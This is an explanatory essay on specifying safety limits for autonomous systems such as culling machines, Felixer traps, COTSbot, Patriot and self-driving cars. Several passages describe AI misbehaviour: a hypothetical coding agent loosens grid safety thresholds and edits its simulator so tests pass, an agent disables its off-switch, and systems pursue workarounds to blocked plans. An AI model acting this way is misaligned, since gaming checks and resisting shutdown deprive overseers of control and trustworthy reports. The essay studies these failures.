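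*Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (2026) applies this kind of limit to AI agents that carry out multi-step tasks. It treats the steps as dependent on one another and gives them a shared budget for extreme risk, so risks that look small individually are counted together. The method uses written rules and language models to estimate how harmful each step could be. According to the paper, biased estimates can lead to needless refusals and missed dangers, and a stricter limit reduces the useful work the agent does and requires more computation. A tail limit is only as reliable as its estimates of very rare events, which are probably the least reliable estimates the system makes.

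### Prohibition at every step

A prohibition removes actions from the choice altogether. In each state s, the machine first works out which actions it may take,

A(s) = {actions whose probability of a forbidden hit is at most ε},

and then picks the highest-scoring action in that set. No bonus can bring an excluded action back. Setting ε to zero sounds safest, but a classifier that never gives complete certainty would then stop the machine from ever firing.

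With any ε above zero, the risk of a violation grows over a long task. If every shot has a 1% chance of hitting a protected animal and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one hit in 100 shots is 63%. To keep that chance near 1%, the limit on each shot has to be about 0.01%. A designer who sets a limit for each step therefore needs to know how many steps the machine will take. A ceiling on the number of shots helps, and it doesn't depend on recognising anything, because the machine only has to count its own actions. However, a ceiling of 120 shots would still allow all 120 to hit protected animals.

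Sometimes prohibitions leave a system with no permitted action. This can't happen to the culling machine if holding fire is always allowed. But suppose an operator forbids a delivery drone to land anywhere except its base and to fly with less than 10% of its battery charge. If a headwind slows its return and the charge drops below 10% before it reaches base, it will break a rule whether it lands or keeps flying. Like the satisficer whose quota is out of reach, the drone then does whatever its programmer wrote for that case, such as reporting an error or repeating the last command.

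One repair is to rank the prohibitions in advance, so that the drone lands in an empty field rather than risk falling on a street. Another is to forbid any action that could lead to a state with no permitted action, which gives the system a property control engineers call recursive feasibility. The drone would then turn back while it still had enough charge to reach its base against the strongest wind in its model. A stronger wind would still leave it without a permitted action, so it needs the ranking too.

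Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, applied their method to MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of text adventure games that labels unethical choices. The method needs a safe default action in every state, but these games have no option to do nothing. Overman and Bayati therefore used the available action with the fewest violations as the default and counted only violations beyond that minimum, so an agent with only bad options could still act without breaking the limit. This works for a game, but the rule forbids only harm that the agent could avoid at that moment. An operator who copies it would allow any kind of harm once an earlier choice had made that harm unavoidable.

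### Allow lists and deny lists

A list avoids some of this arithmetic by naming things directly, but it is weak when the machine meets something its author did not foresee.

If the island's deny list names only the protected species, people and dogs, the machine may shoot a goat that strays from a farm. An allow list that contains only the pest would spare the goat, but it would also spare a second pest species that had arrived by ship. Because a deny list generally fails by permitting harm and an allow list by leaving useful work undone, the allow list is usually the better choice when the action is irreversible, as killing is. A deny list can be safer when failing to act is the greater danger. For example, a smoke alarm that ignores only shower steam is better than one that reacts only to fires it has seen before.

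An allow list protects less than it appears to if the classifier has no "none of these" category. A classifier with only two categories, pest and protected animal, has to put a goat in one of them and may classify it as a pest, which would make it an allowed target. An entry can also be too broad. If an AI agent may run any script, its allow list in effect includes everything a script can do.

A list is also harder to rely on when the system searches for ways around it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, called this problem the "nearest unblocked strategy". Suppose a system's highest-scoring plan is harmful and its designer forbids it. The system's objective hasn't changed, so it looks for the best remaining plan. This is often a close variant of the forbidden plan, because it shares the features that gave that plan a high score. The designer forbids the variant, and the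 process repeats. For example, suppose a culling machine gets a point for any carcass but may not shoot protected animals. It could drive them over a cliff instead, and if the designer forbids that, it could leave a gate open so that dogs kill them.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes a hypothetical coding agent that follows the same pattern. The agent maintains the software of an electricity grid, and its objective rewards few outages and good results in simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which occur when a sensor reading crosses a threshold, so the agent loosens the thresholds. The tests should catch this, but the agent also modifies the simulator so that the software still passes. The grid now has fewer outages but is much closer to a serious blackout. Marklund and colleagues note that a designer can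 typically fix any one failure after identifying it. But there are too many possible failures to list in advance.

This argument matters more when the system can search more widely. A culling machine that can only drive, aim and fire has few ways around a rule, and a designer might block all of them, but an agent that can write software has far more. In both cases, the objective encourages workarounds because it still rewards the harm. Counting only verified pests removes the reward for driving protected animals over a cliff, which does more good than a longer deny list.

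### Penalties for side effects

Some researchers have tried to write one limit that covers harms nobody has listed. The best-developed version is attainable utility preservation (AUP), which Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) introduced in *Conservative Agency*. AUP is based on the observation that a harmful action usually interferes with many goals. Breaking a vase, for example, makes it harder to achieve any goal that involves the vase. A system that preserves its ability to pursue many goals therefore tends to preserve its ability to pursue the goal its designer should have written.

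The designer gives the agent a set of auxiliary reward functions R₁, R₂ and so on, which can be random. For each one, Qᵢ(s, a) is the total reward the agent could collect if it took action a in state s and then pursued Rᵢ as well as possible, with later rewards discounted. Writing ∅ for doing nothing, the penalty is

penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|,

and the agent maximises

R(s, a) − λ × penalty(s, a) / Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅).

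The penalty counts gains in ability as well as losses. If it counted only losses, an agent that hid to avoid being switched off would incur no penalty, since staying on helps with almost every goal. The penalty also compares each action with doing nothing at that step. If it instead compared the world with one in which the agent had never acted, an agent rewarded for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt could collect the reward and then put the vase back on the belt to reduce the penalty.

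Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five small grid worlds where an agent could permanently push a crate into a corner, bump into a person, disable its off-switch, rescue a vase and then put it back, or block a pallet on its way to someone. The designers' reward had no term for these side effects. Using only random auxiliary rewards, AUP agents did useful work while avoiding side effects. In the crate world, as few as five such rewards were enough.

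One version, which learned without a model of its world, disabled the off-switch. The formula compares disabling the switch now with waiting one step, but an agent that waits can still disable it on the next step, so the formula finds almost no difference between the two. In a simplified case with the experiment's discount rate, the penalty for disabling the switch is 1 when it should be about 250. Versions that planned several steps ahead could correct for this.

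AUP would help the culling machine less than these results suggest. Killing a pest is as irreversible as killing a look-alike, so the penalties would be similar, and AUP can't replace a target rule. If the objective rewards killing only pests, the penalty can make the machine hold fire when it is unsure of the target. If the objective rewards every kill, any penalty strong enough to stop the machine from killing look-alikes will probably stop it from killing pests too.

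In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) extended attainable utility preservation (AUP) to larger simulated worlds and found that a single random auxiliary reward was enough to avoid many side effects. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) observes that researchers have mostly studied the unwanted effects of language-model agents during evaluation, for instance by replacing an agent's tools with simulated ones to reveal risky actions.

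Overman and Bayati have adapted the AUP formula for such agents. They list three limitations of the original. It needs the Q-values of every auxiliary reward, offers no principled way to choose λ, and guarantees nothing about how often violations occur. They replace the Q-values with scores from several overseers, which can be smaller language models. The penalty is the total difference between the overseers' scores for an action and their scores for a safe default. After each step the system updates the weight of the penalty:

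new λ = old λ + η × (loss − α).

Here α is the rate of violations that the operator will accept, and η sets the size of the adjustment. The weight rises after a violation and falls after a safe step, much as the price in a budget adjusts to the amount spent. If the default action is always safe, the average loss after n steps is at most

α + ((λ̄ − λ₀)/η + 1) / n,

where λ₀ is the starting weight and λ̄ is a weight high enough to make the agent always choose the default.

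In one MACHIAVELLI game, Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the actions and five copies of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 scored them. Each figure is an average over ten runs of 100 steps:

| Target violation rate | Actual violation rate | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always the default action | 0% | 35.0 |
| 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| No limit | 21.5% | 54.0 |

At the 15% target, the agent committed about 40% fewer violations than the agent with no limit and earned about the same reward. Rewards varied considerably between runs, so small differences mean little.

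The actual rates were much closer to the targets than the formula guarantees. The starting weight was zero and η was 0.1, so if λ̄ were 1, the bound for the 5% target after 100 steps would be 16%. The labels that set the weight also came from Sonnet, so a violation Sonnet missed would not have made the agent more cautious. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that controlling a long-run rate is poorly suited to extremely rare catastrophes. The weight rises only after a violation, which is acceptable for a lie in a text game but not for a missile fired at an airliner.

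### Inferring the limit

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, took a different approach to omissions. They treat the objective that a designer wrote as evidence about what the designer wanted, given the situations the designer had in mind. Their model assumes that

P(written objective | true objective) ∝ exp(β × true score),

where the true score measures, by the true objective, the behaviour that the written one produces in the setting the designer had in mind. A larger β means a more competent designer. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each possible true objective.

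In one example, a designer expects a robot to cross dirt and grass on its way to a target. She gives the target a value of 1, dirt 0.1 and grass −0.2, and doesn't think of lava. Because the setting she considered has no lava, the values she chose are as consistent with a true objective that heavily penalises lava as with one that ignores it. The robot should therefore conclude that it doesn't know the value of lava. It then plans cautiously by choosing the route whose worst score, across a sample of plausible true objectives, is highest.

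Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this on maps that were 5% lava. Robots that followed the written objective literally went into the lava more often than robots that used inverse reward design. Avoidance was reliable when the robot had a separate indicator for each kind of terrain. Every method did worse when a classifier first sorted the terrain into the known categories, because the classifier could mistake some of the lava for the target, the same problem as with the goat on the allow list.

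The cautious robot also avoids unfamiliar things that are good, such as a second pest species it should cull. The method protects only what was absent from the setting the designer considered. Suppose the operator of the culling machine tested the objective on an island full of look-alikes but forgot to mention them. The method is based on the assumption that the written objective worked well there, so the machine would treat the omission as evidence that the look-alikes don't matter. The method also needs a set of candidate objectives that includes something close to the true one.

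Two follow-ups in 2018 gave the designer more chances to supply information. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, the designer writes a separate objective for each test environment, and the system infers a common true objective from all of them. In *Active Inverse Reward Design*, the system asks the designer to compare possible objectives. Both methods reduce the chance that one oversight will decide the outcome, but they still depend on a designer who can recognise a good objective in the cases presented.

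A system can also infer limits from what people do. Dexter Scobee and Shankar Sastry published a method for this in 2020. It assumes that the system knows the people's goal, and it looks for actions that would have served that goal well but that they never took. It then adds the prohibition that best explains why they didn't take those actions, and repeats the search. Scobee and Sastry applied the method to recordings of people walking around an obstacle, where the unused direct path is evidence of a blocked area.

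If the island's hunters never entered a wood full of pests, this method would infer that the wood is off limits. The wood might be a nature reserve, or the hunters might just have been avoiding nettles. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, from the first section, shows why more recordings can't distinguish between these explanations without an assumption about how the hunters choose. Demonstrations also contain no information about limits that never came up, such as whether to spare goats if no hunter ever met one.

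Training a system on examples of mistakes does not necessarily teach it when to stop and check with a person. *Small agents should know what their tools do* reports training small agents on pairs of examples, with each pair isolating one kind of mistake. On new tasks where it was unclear which contact the user meant, none of the trained versions learned to ask.

### How much a specification can leave out

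No list, penalty or set of examples covers everything, so designers need to know how much harm an omission can do. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares the problem to drafting a contract. Both involve turning broad intentions into usable terms, and some of the intentions get lost. Courts and customs can fill gaps in a contract, but an AI system has only what its designers and its training have given it.

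In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model the world mathematically as L attributes that a person values. More of any attribute is better for the person, but limited resources force trade-offs between them. The person gives a robot an objective that mentions only J < L of these attributes, and the robot pursues it indefinitely. They prove that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute missing from the objective ends up at its lowest possible value. This happens because the robot will give up some of a missing attribute whenever doing so gains it even slightly more of a listed one.

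One example is a website that recommends content. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being, and the squares of the four values can add up to at most 100. The best total is 20, with each value at 5. If no value can fall below zero and the objective mentions only revenue and engagement, the system raises those two to about 7.1 and lets the others fall to zero. The total is then about 14.1, which is a real but limited loss.

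A second theorem gives two conditions under which endlessly pursuing any incomplete objective makes the person worse off without limit. Any sufficiently extreme change to the world must be either impossible or bad for the person, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall very far. On the island, the number of look-alikes can't fall below zero, so the loss depends on how bad their extinction would be.

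The theorems' assumptions leave several ways to avoid the problem. The theorems apply to objectives for which more is always better, so they don't cover a quota that stops adding points at 120, although uncertainty about the count can restore some of the pressure to keep going. They also concern the long run. In the website example, the total rises at first, and stopping early would keep the gain. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell examined two further remedies. If the robot can hold every unmentioned attribute constant, improvements in its objective are real improvements, which supports the idea behind side-effect penalties. But a robot can't easily hold constant something that nobody has described to it.

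The other remedy is to let the person update the objective at regular intervals. This guarantees improvement, at least for a while, if the robot wastes no resources, changes the world slowly relative to how often the person checks, and always works on the attributes that matter most at the time. There is no guarantee if the robot can do unlimited damage between updates. The culling machine would have to stop after each pass for a count of the look-alikes, and have no way to prevent the stop.

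Marklund and colleagues ask how much information a safe objective has to contain. They consider an agent that knows its environment, chooses the best possible plan and receives a score that depends only on the outcome. The designer fixes the score in advance. They call a result catastrophic if its value falls below a threshold V, which they place between the value of random, harmless behaviour and the much lower value of perfectly pursuing an unrelated objective. To stay above V, the objective must carry at least

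(1 / a) × D

bits of information about what the designer wants. Here a is the probability that a capable agent could bring about a given outcome, taking the outcome for which that probability is highest. D measures how much information it takes to pick out a safe outcome. The factor 1/a arises because any particular safe outcome will probably be out of reach, so the objective has to rank a great many alternatives correctly.

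Whether the bound is prohibitive depends on the numbers. Suppose a is one in a billion, V is 0.5 and pursuit of an unrelated objective has a value near 0.001. D is then about 4 bits, and the bound is 4 billion bits, or half a gigabyte, which is small compared with AI training data. Marklund and colleagues suppose that in their coding example it could take terabytes to specify a single safe outcome, and that the designer might need millions or billions of such outcomes. The theorem holds for either set of numbers, but it doesn't show which is closer to a real system.

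It also assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so an agent that learns a crash in one street is bad learns nothing about a crash in the next. A second version allows perfect generalisation within groups of similar outcomes but none between groups. People and trained models generalise much more flexibly than this. Marklund and colleagues argue that generalisation is unlikely to solve the problem, but leave a fuller treatment to later work.

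Their result concerns only scores for outcomes, so it doesn't cover rules that judge an action directly, such as "do not fire beyond the fence". A designer can also update the objective as the agent works, or limit how hard the agent optimises. They proved that under mild conditions, for any amount of information, however small, some objective combined with some degree of restraint does better than harmless random behaviour. The restraint keeps the agent close to a base policy, as Taylor's quantilizers do. The theorem shows only that a suitable degree of restraint exists, so the designer still has to find it.

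An objective can also be wrong even when it leaves nothing out. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) consider an agent that passes a test of agreement with human values before its release. In their example, the agent controls two railway switches, each of which can send a train straight on or make it turn. If both trains turn, they crash.

| Outcome | Value to people | Value to the agent |
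|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The agent agrees with people about three of the four outcomes, but it would choose the crash. Cross and colleagues proved that if people regard no outcome as perfect, such an agent can pass a test that allows even one disagreement. With 20 switches there are more than a million combinations, and the agent could be right about all but one. In a continuous version of the model, a catastrophic objective can pass any test that allows some error, however strict the test is.

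They also considered agents that value every attribute people value but weigh them differently. This answers a criticism of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, which looked only at objectives that leave attributes out. A restaurant agent that values both the number of meals and customer satisfaction may still buy the cheapest ingredients and sacrifice satisfaction completely. How bad the result can be depends on the worst option at which neither attribute can improve without reducing the other.

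These proofs show that a catastrophic objective can pass the test, not that training is likely to produce one. Cross and colleagues expect that under a strict test the most natural objectives would be well aligned. The railway's designers also know that a crash is the worst outcome, so they can rule it out by prohibiting the system from turning both trains at once, which a high rate of agreement wouldn't do. The problem remains when nobody has identified the worst outcome, or when the system can't recognise the situation that leads to it.

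## How a system recognises a target

A rule against killing protected animals works only if the culling machine can identify them. The machine's classifier uses a few measurements, and if those don't capture a difference between a pest and a look-alike, no later step can recover it.

### From sensor to shot

The Felixer is an Australian device for killing feral cats. It stands beside a track and squirts poisonous gel onto the flank of a passing cat, which swallows the poison when it grooms itself.

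Rickards, Read and colleagues (2022), in *Is the Felixer cat control device safe for marsupial carnivores?*, describe how the device chooses its targets. Four laser rangefinders (lidar sensors) point across the track in a diamond pattern. When an animal breaks a beam, the device records the time and the distance. To count as a cat or fox, the animal must break both activation beams at the same time and at about the same distance. It must not break the top beam, as a tall animal would, or block the bottom beam for longer than a walking cat's legs do. Its speed must also match that of a cat or fox. The device fires if the animal passes every test.

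The device therefore classes anything that breaks the beams in this way as a cat. Rickards and colleagues tested it in Tasmania, setting it to take photographs instead of firing. It targeted spotted-tailed quolls in only one of 507 passes and eastern quolls in none of 154, although the researchers had expected these cat-sized spotted marsupials to be at high risk. This is probably because quolls have shorter legs than cats and a bounding gait. The device targeted endangered Tasmanian devils in 23.1% of 528 passes, and cats in 48.1% of theirs. Where devils and cats pass equally often, about one shot in three would hit a devil.

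Some devils and cats break the beams in the same way, so the four readings cannot be used to distinguish those animals. The device would need another sensor, and newer models have a camera with a trained image classifier.

### What a score of 97% means

A trained classifier usually gives a score between 0 and 1. The scores are calibrated if, among all the animals with a score of s, a share s really are pests:

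P(pest | score = s) = s.

To check this, a tester groups animals of known species by score and counts the pests in each group. Suppose 200 animals have scores near 0.97 but only 170 of them, or 85%, are pests. The classifier is then overconfident. The penalty of 20 in the last section gave a firing threshold of about 0.95, which was meant to accept a 5% risk of killing a protected animal. The machine would fire on animals in this group even though the risk is 15%.

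Classifiers are often overconfident. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) found that the networks of the time tended to give scores that were too high, and that a simple correction called temperature scaling often removed most of the error. It divides the network's raw scores by a constant before converting them to probabilities. With a constant of 2, a score of 99% becomes 91%. The order of the animals stays the same, so the scores become more accurate but the classifier gets no better at telling pests from look-alikes. Even a perfectly calibrated classifier can be useless. If 10% of the animals are pests, a classifier that gives every animal a score of 10% is perfectly calibrated but can't tell which ones are pests.

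Calibration also depends on the base rate. Suppose engineers calibrate the classifier on an island where 10% of the animals are pests, then move the machine to one where only 1% are. On the first island, a score of 0.97 means odds of about 32 to 1 that the animal is a pest. The odds before classification are 1 to 9 on the first island and 1 to 99 on the second, eleven times lower. For an animal that looks the same on the second island, the odds therefore fall to about 3 to 1, or 75%, but the classifier still gives it 0.97. The culling machine also causes this kind of shift as it removes pests.

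### Choosing a threshold

A higher threshold spares more protected animals but lets more pests escape. The Felixer trials measured both effects.

*Effectiveness of the Felixer grooming trap for the control of feral cats* (Moseby, McGregor and Read, 2020) reports a six-week trial of 20 devices in a fenced desert paddock. The devices fired at 33 of 43 passing cats (77%) and did not fire in 1,024 other passes, including 358 by birds and 165 by burrowing bettongs. The cats they missed had crouched or crossed at an angle. The 1,024 passes were not fully independent, because two devices recorded 78% of the bird passes, mostly from birds that repeatedly stood in front of them. Even if the passes had been independent, the true rate of firing at non-targets could still be about 0.3%.

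Pedler, Read and colleagues (2024), in *Operational field trialling of Felixer™ grooming traps*, report a longer trial in the Strzelecki Desert. Over 30 months, up to nine devices recorded 17,425 events, in which they fired at 292 of 1,144 cats and one of four foxes. They also fired 11 times by mistake, at nine kangaroos, a bilby and a tumbleweed. The kangaroos were moving slowly on all fours, which made them low enough to pass as cats. The lidar models had a conservative setting and a less strict standard one:

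| Setting | Cat passes fired at | Kangaroo passes fired at |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative, lidar | 20–23% | 4 of 979 (0.41%) |
| Standard, lidar | 40–43% | 5 of 222 (2.25%) |
| AI camera | 44% | None |

The standard setting roughly doubled the share of cats fired at and raised the kangaroo error rate more than fivefold, although the error-rate comparison is based on nine errors. The AI camera made no errors, which suggests it avoids this trade-off, but it ran for only 601 device-nights. A camera with the lidar models' average error rate would be expected to make 1.4 errors in that time and would have about a one-in-four chance of making none.

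Pedler and colleagues reported a target specificity of 99.93% for the device. That average includes thousands of mice, passing vehicles and windblown debris, few of which resemble a cat. For red kangaroos and euros, a smaller kangaroo species, the error rate was 0.7%, about ten times the average error rate. Precision, which also depends on the base rate, was 96% (293 of the 304 shots were at cats or foxes).

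The right setting depends on the harm from each kind of error. It would take ten cartridges to give an average female red kangaroo a dose that kills half of such animals, so a mistaken shot probably does it little harm. A missed cat can do serious harm. One small cat got into a fenced reserve for native mammals and passed a device six times before it fired, and the cat died 30 days after its discovery. Pedler and colleagues think the standard setting or the AI camera could be used in dry areas with no cat-sized native animals. Rickards and colleagues disclose that John Read, who co-wrote all three studies, runs the company that develops the device.

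### Things that fit no category

A high threshold may not save the goat from the last section, which a classifier with two categories had to put in one of them. The culling machine's network produces a raw score z for each category and converts these scores to probabilities with the softmax formula:

P(pest) = e^(z_pest) / (e^(z_pest) + e^(z_protected)).

The two probabilities always add up to 1. Suppose the goat gets a raw score of −4 for "pest" and −9 for "protected", meaning it matches neither. The formula gives a 99.3% probability of a pest, the same as for an animal with raw scores of 2 and −3. The formula uses only the difference between the raw scores, so it discards the evidence that the goat fits neither category, and the 99.3% means only that "pest" fits better than "protected".

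The early Felixers made a similar error without a neural network. The anthropologist Reardon-Smith (2025, *The bush turkey among the cats*) reports that when rangers took the device, which was designed for the desert, to rainforests and islands, it fired at koalas, bush turkeys, wallabies and lambs. The maker added the AI camera in response, but rangers still have to train it at each new site, usually by running it in camera-only mode for several months until it stops misidentifying other animals. Reardon-Smith gives no error rates. Page, in *Deploying AI in the war against feral cats*, reports that cat activity fell during a trial of the AI version in Western Australia in 2025 and 2026, but scientists are still analysing the data and have not yet given error figures.

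One remedy is to add a "none of these" category. It works for things that resemble its training examples, so a category trained on goats and dogs may miss a koala. Another remedy is a separate detector for unfamiliar inputs. The detector can check whether the raw scores are low for every category, which is information that softmax discards, or measure how far an image is from the training images. The machine holds fire if the result is beyond some cut-off.

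These detectors can fail badly. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) trained models on photographs of animals and vehicles to estimate how probable an image was. The models gave higher probabilities to pictures of house numbers than to the kind of photographs they had learned from. The designer also has to set the cut-off without examples of the unfamiliar things the system will meet. And a detector can find only what looks unfamiliar to its sensors, so it would miss a Tasmanian devil that breaks the Felixer's beams exactly as a cat does.

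### Asking a person

When a classification is uncertain, the machine can refer the decision to a person. With the culling machine's penalty of 20, and p again the probability of a pest, firing has an expected score of p − 20(1 − p) and holding fire scores zero. If each referral deducts 0.1 for staff time and the person is always right, referring scores p − 0.1, which is the best option when p is between 0.10 and 0.995. Suppose instead that the person approves every pest but also wrongly approves one protected animal in ten. The expected score for referring becomes p − 2(1 − p) − 0.1, which is above zero only if p is more than 0.70. Below that, the machine should hold fire without referring, so a designer who assumes the person is always right would have it refer many animals it should leave alone.

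The COTSbot, an underwater robot from Queensland University of Technology, looks for crown-of-thorns starfish, which eat coral, and kills them by injection. It was designed to be able to withhold the injection. According to the American Society of Mechanical Engineers article *Underwater Drone Hunts Coral-Eating Crown-of-Thorns Starfish*, an early detector relied on the starfish's spiky texture. It reached about 65% accuracy and was hard to improve, partly because some corals are spiky too. The team then turned to shape, structure and colour.

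Dayoub, Dunbabin and Corke describe the later design in *Robotic detection and tracking of Crown-of-Thorns starfish* (2015). A random forest, which combines the outputs of many decision trees into a probability, analyses each image. A particle filter then keeps many estimates of the starfish's position and gives more weight to those the random forest supports, so evidence builds up across frames. They tested this in a laboratory, with a robotic arm moving a camera over life-size pictures of starfish on a reef. This was a reasonable test of tracking, but it can't show how often the robot would inject the wrong animal at sea.

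Cosmos' *Robot delivers lethal injection to crown of thorns starfish* reports that during many of the sea trials, people on a boat checked each starfish through the robot's cameras and approved the injection. The robot injected without approval only later. Dayoub told the magazine that the goal was to avoid any false positives. According to Gizmodo Australia, when the robot could not identify a starfish with confidence, it took a photograph for a person to check later. Skipping a starfish does little harm, because the robot can inject it another day.

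ASME reports 99% accuracy for the COTSbot after several hundred runs, and QUT (2018) claimed 99.4% for its smaller successor, RangerBot. ASME doesn't say how many other animals the COTSbot met or wrongly injected, and an accuracy figure can't replace those counts. For example, if one object in 200 is a crown-of-thorns starfish, a detector that never reports one is 99.5% accurate.

More recent results are lower, though they come from a different system. *The COTS Surveillance System (CSS)* (Bainbridge, Armin and colleagues, 2025) describes a towed camera that finds the starfish but doesn't kill them. It was 87% accurate for starfish and 40% accurate for the scars they leave on coral; the report treats 80% or more as good enough for routine use. At low densities, the scars were a better sign of starfish than sightings of the animals. But snails and coral bleaching also leave scars, so a robot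 that injected wherever it found one would often be responding to damage that starfish didn't cause.

Abstaining works less well when waiting is risky. Lung and Carlson (2026) report in *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* that Waymo's robotaxis stopped and blocked other cars during a power failure in San Francisco in December 2025 because the traffic lights were out.

### A guarantee on average

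A system that can abstain needs a rule for when its classifier is too unsure. Conformal prediction provides one by replacing the single predicted category with a set of categories. The set is mathematically guaranteed to contain the right category with a chosen probability, say 95%, and the method works with any classifier, even a badly calibrated one.

The operator runs the classifier on 999 animals of known species. Each animal gets an error score equal to 1 minus the probability the classifier gave to its true category. The operator sorts these scores and calls the 950th smallest q. For a new animal, the system forms a set of every category with a probability of at least 1 − q. If q is 0.8, an animal rated 97% pest and 3% protected gets the set {pest}, and the machine fires. An animal rated 60% pest and 40% protected gets both categories, so the machine holds fire or asks.

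The guarantee holds if the new animal comes from the same population as the 999. Its error score is then equally likely to take any of the 1,000 ranks, so it has at least a 95% chance of being among the 950 lowest, in which case the set contains the true category. Statisticians call this probability "coverage".

The 95% is an average over all the animals, which can hide a disaster for a rare one. Suppose the island also has a rare protected species that the classifier usually takes for the pest:

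| | Animals met | True category in the set | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pests | 100 | 97 | 97% |
| Common protected species | 860 | 843 | 98% |
| Rare protected species | 40 | 10 | 25% |
| All animals | 1,000 | 950 | 95% |

The guarantee holds even though the method misses 30 of the 40 rare animals. If the sets for those 30 contain only "pest", the machine kills three-quarters of the rare animals it meets. The method could miss all 40 and still meet the guarantee, because an error rate of 5% allows 50 misses in 1,000 animals. It could likewise miss every member of any group that makes up less than 5% of the total.

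The operator can instead calculate a separate q for each species, which guarantees 95% coverage for each. This takes at least 19 known examples of the species. With fewer, the rare species has to go into every set and the machine never fires. But 95% is too low for a lethal machine, since it would allow up to 45 errors among 900 protected animals, five times as many as the machine made on its first pass. A guarantee of 99.9% needs at least 999 examples, more than a rare species is likely to have. Even then, the guarantee is an average over the species, so the method could still fail to recognise most of its young.

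The ranking argument also fails if conditions change. Animals photographed in the dry season may not represent those that pass a muddy lens in the wet season. The animals left after the machine's first pass differ from the 999. A goat belongs to none of the system's categories, so no set can contain a correct category for it.

Gibbs and Candès proposed a repair in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (2021). Their method enlarges the sets after each error and shrinks them after each success, much as Overman and Bayati adjust the weight of their penalty. This keeps the long-run error rate near its target even when conditions change. Both methods have the weakness of reacting only after a mistake, and this one also requires the system to learn each animal's true identity soon after classifying it.

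### Patriot in 2003

On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air-defence battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado that was returning to base, killing both crew members. The Royal Air Force's board of inquiry found that the system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The radar had tracked the Tornado, so the error was in classification. The system's criteria for such missiles were very broad because they covered the many types used worldwide, and the descending Tornado met them. The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have.

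The battery also sent the Tornado a coded radio challenge, known as identification friend or foe, which should have caught the mistake, but the aircraft did not answer. The board concluded that the aircraft's equipment had probably failed without warning its crew. The battery was still waiting for much of its communications equipment, so its operators had a poor picture of the surrounding airspace. They had about a minute to decide, and their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the software. The board believed that if the operators had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed.

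The operators treated a failure to answer as a sign of an enemy. The strength of that sign depended on how many friendly flights there were for each enemy missile. In its 2005 review of Patriot's performance, the US Defense Science Board counted 41,000 coalition flights and nine engagements with ballistic missiles, a ratio of more than 4,000 to one. If 1% of the friendly flights failed to answer, there would be over 40 such flights for every missile engagement. The Board found that the identification equipment had performed very poorly. It added that, with about 60 batteries and launch units deployed, friendly aircraft were observed so often that even a very unlikely error could be expected to happen.

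On 2 April, Patriot missiles also shot down a US Navy F/A-18 Hornet, killing the pilot, after the system mistook the aircraft for a ballistic missile. The review concluded that Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks, and it recommended more operator control. In the Tornado case, the main faults were the overly broad category and a response to doubt that favoured firing, neither of which a more sensitive radar would have corrected.

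### Uber in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed what the system had recorded:

| Seconds before impact | Category | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
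| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| About 4 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating | Stationary, or along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

The sensors detected Herzberg in time, but the system never classed her as a pedestrian. The NTSB found that its design did not allow for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. The system also discarded an object's earlier positions whenever it changed the object's category, so each time it reclassified Herzberg it lost the evidence of where she was going. It treated an object in the category "other" as stationary unless it had a record of the object moving. The COTSbot's particle filter, by contrast, carries evidence from frame to frame even when the classifier's confidence is low.

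When the system finally predicted a collision, it waited a second before acting. Uber had added this delay because false alarms made the car brake unnecessarily. The car was travelling at about 44 miles an hour, or 20 metres a second. At the system's maximum braking of 7 metres per second squared, it needed about 28 metres to stop, a distance it covered in 1.4 seconds at that speed. Ignoring any delay in the brakes, the car could have stopped in time if it had started braking 2.6 seconds before impact, when the system first classed her as a bicycle. By 1.2 seconds before impact, it could no longer avoid hitting her, though braking at once would have reduced the speed of the impact.

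Uber relied on the safety driver to cover gaps in the software, but she was looking at her phone. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's inadequate safety procedures among the contributing factors. The software's faults were in its object categories and how it responded to uncertainty. To avoid hitting an object in the road, a car needs to detect the object's position and motion, and it can often brake before classifying the object.

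### Waymo and school buses

In most of the United States, drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In October 2025, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) began investigating reports that Waymo's cars were passing such buses. Waymo updated the software on more than 3,000 cars in November and announced a recall of those cars in December.

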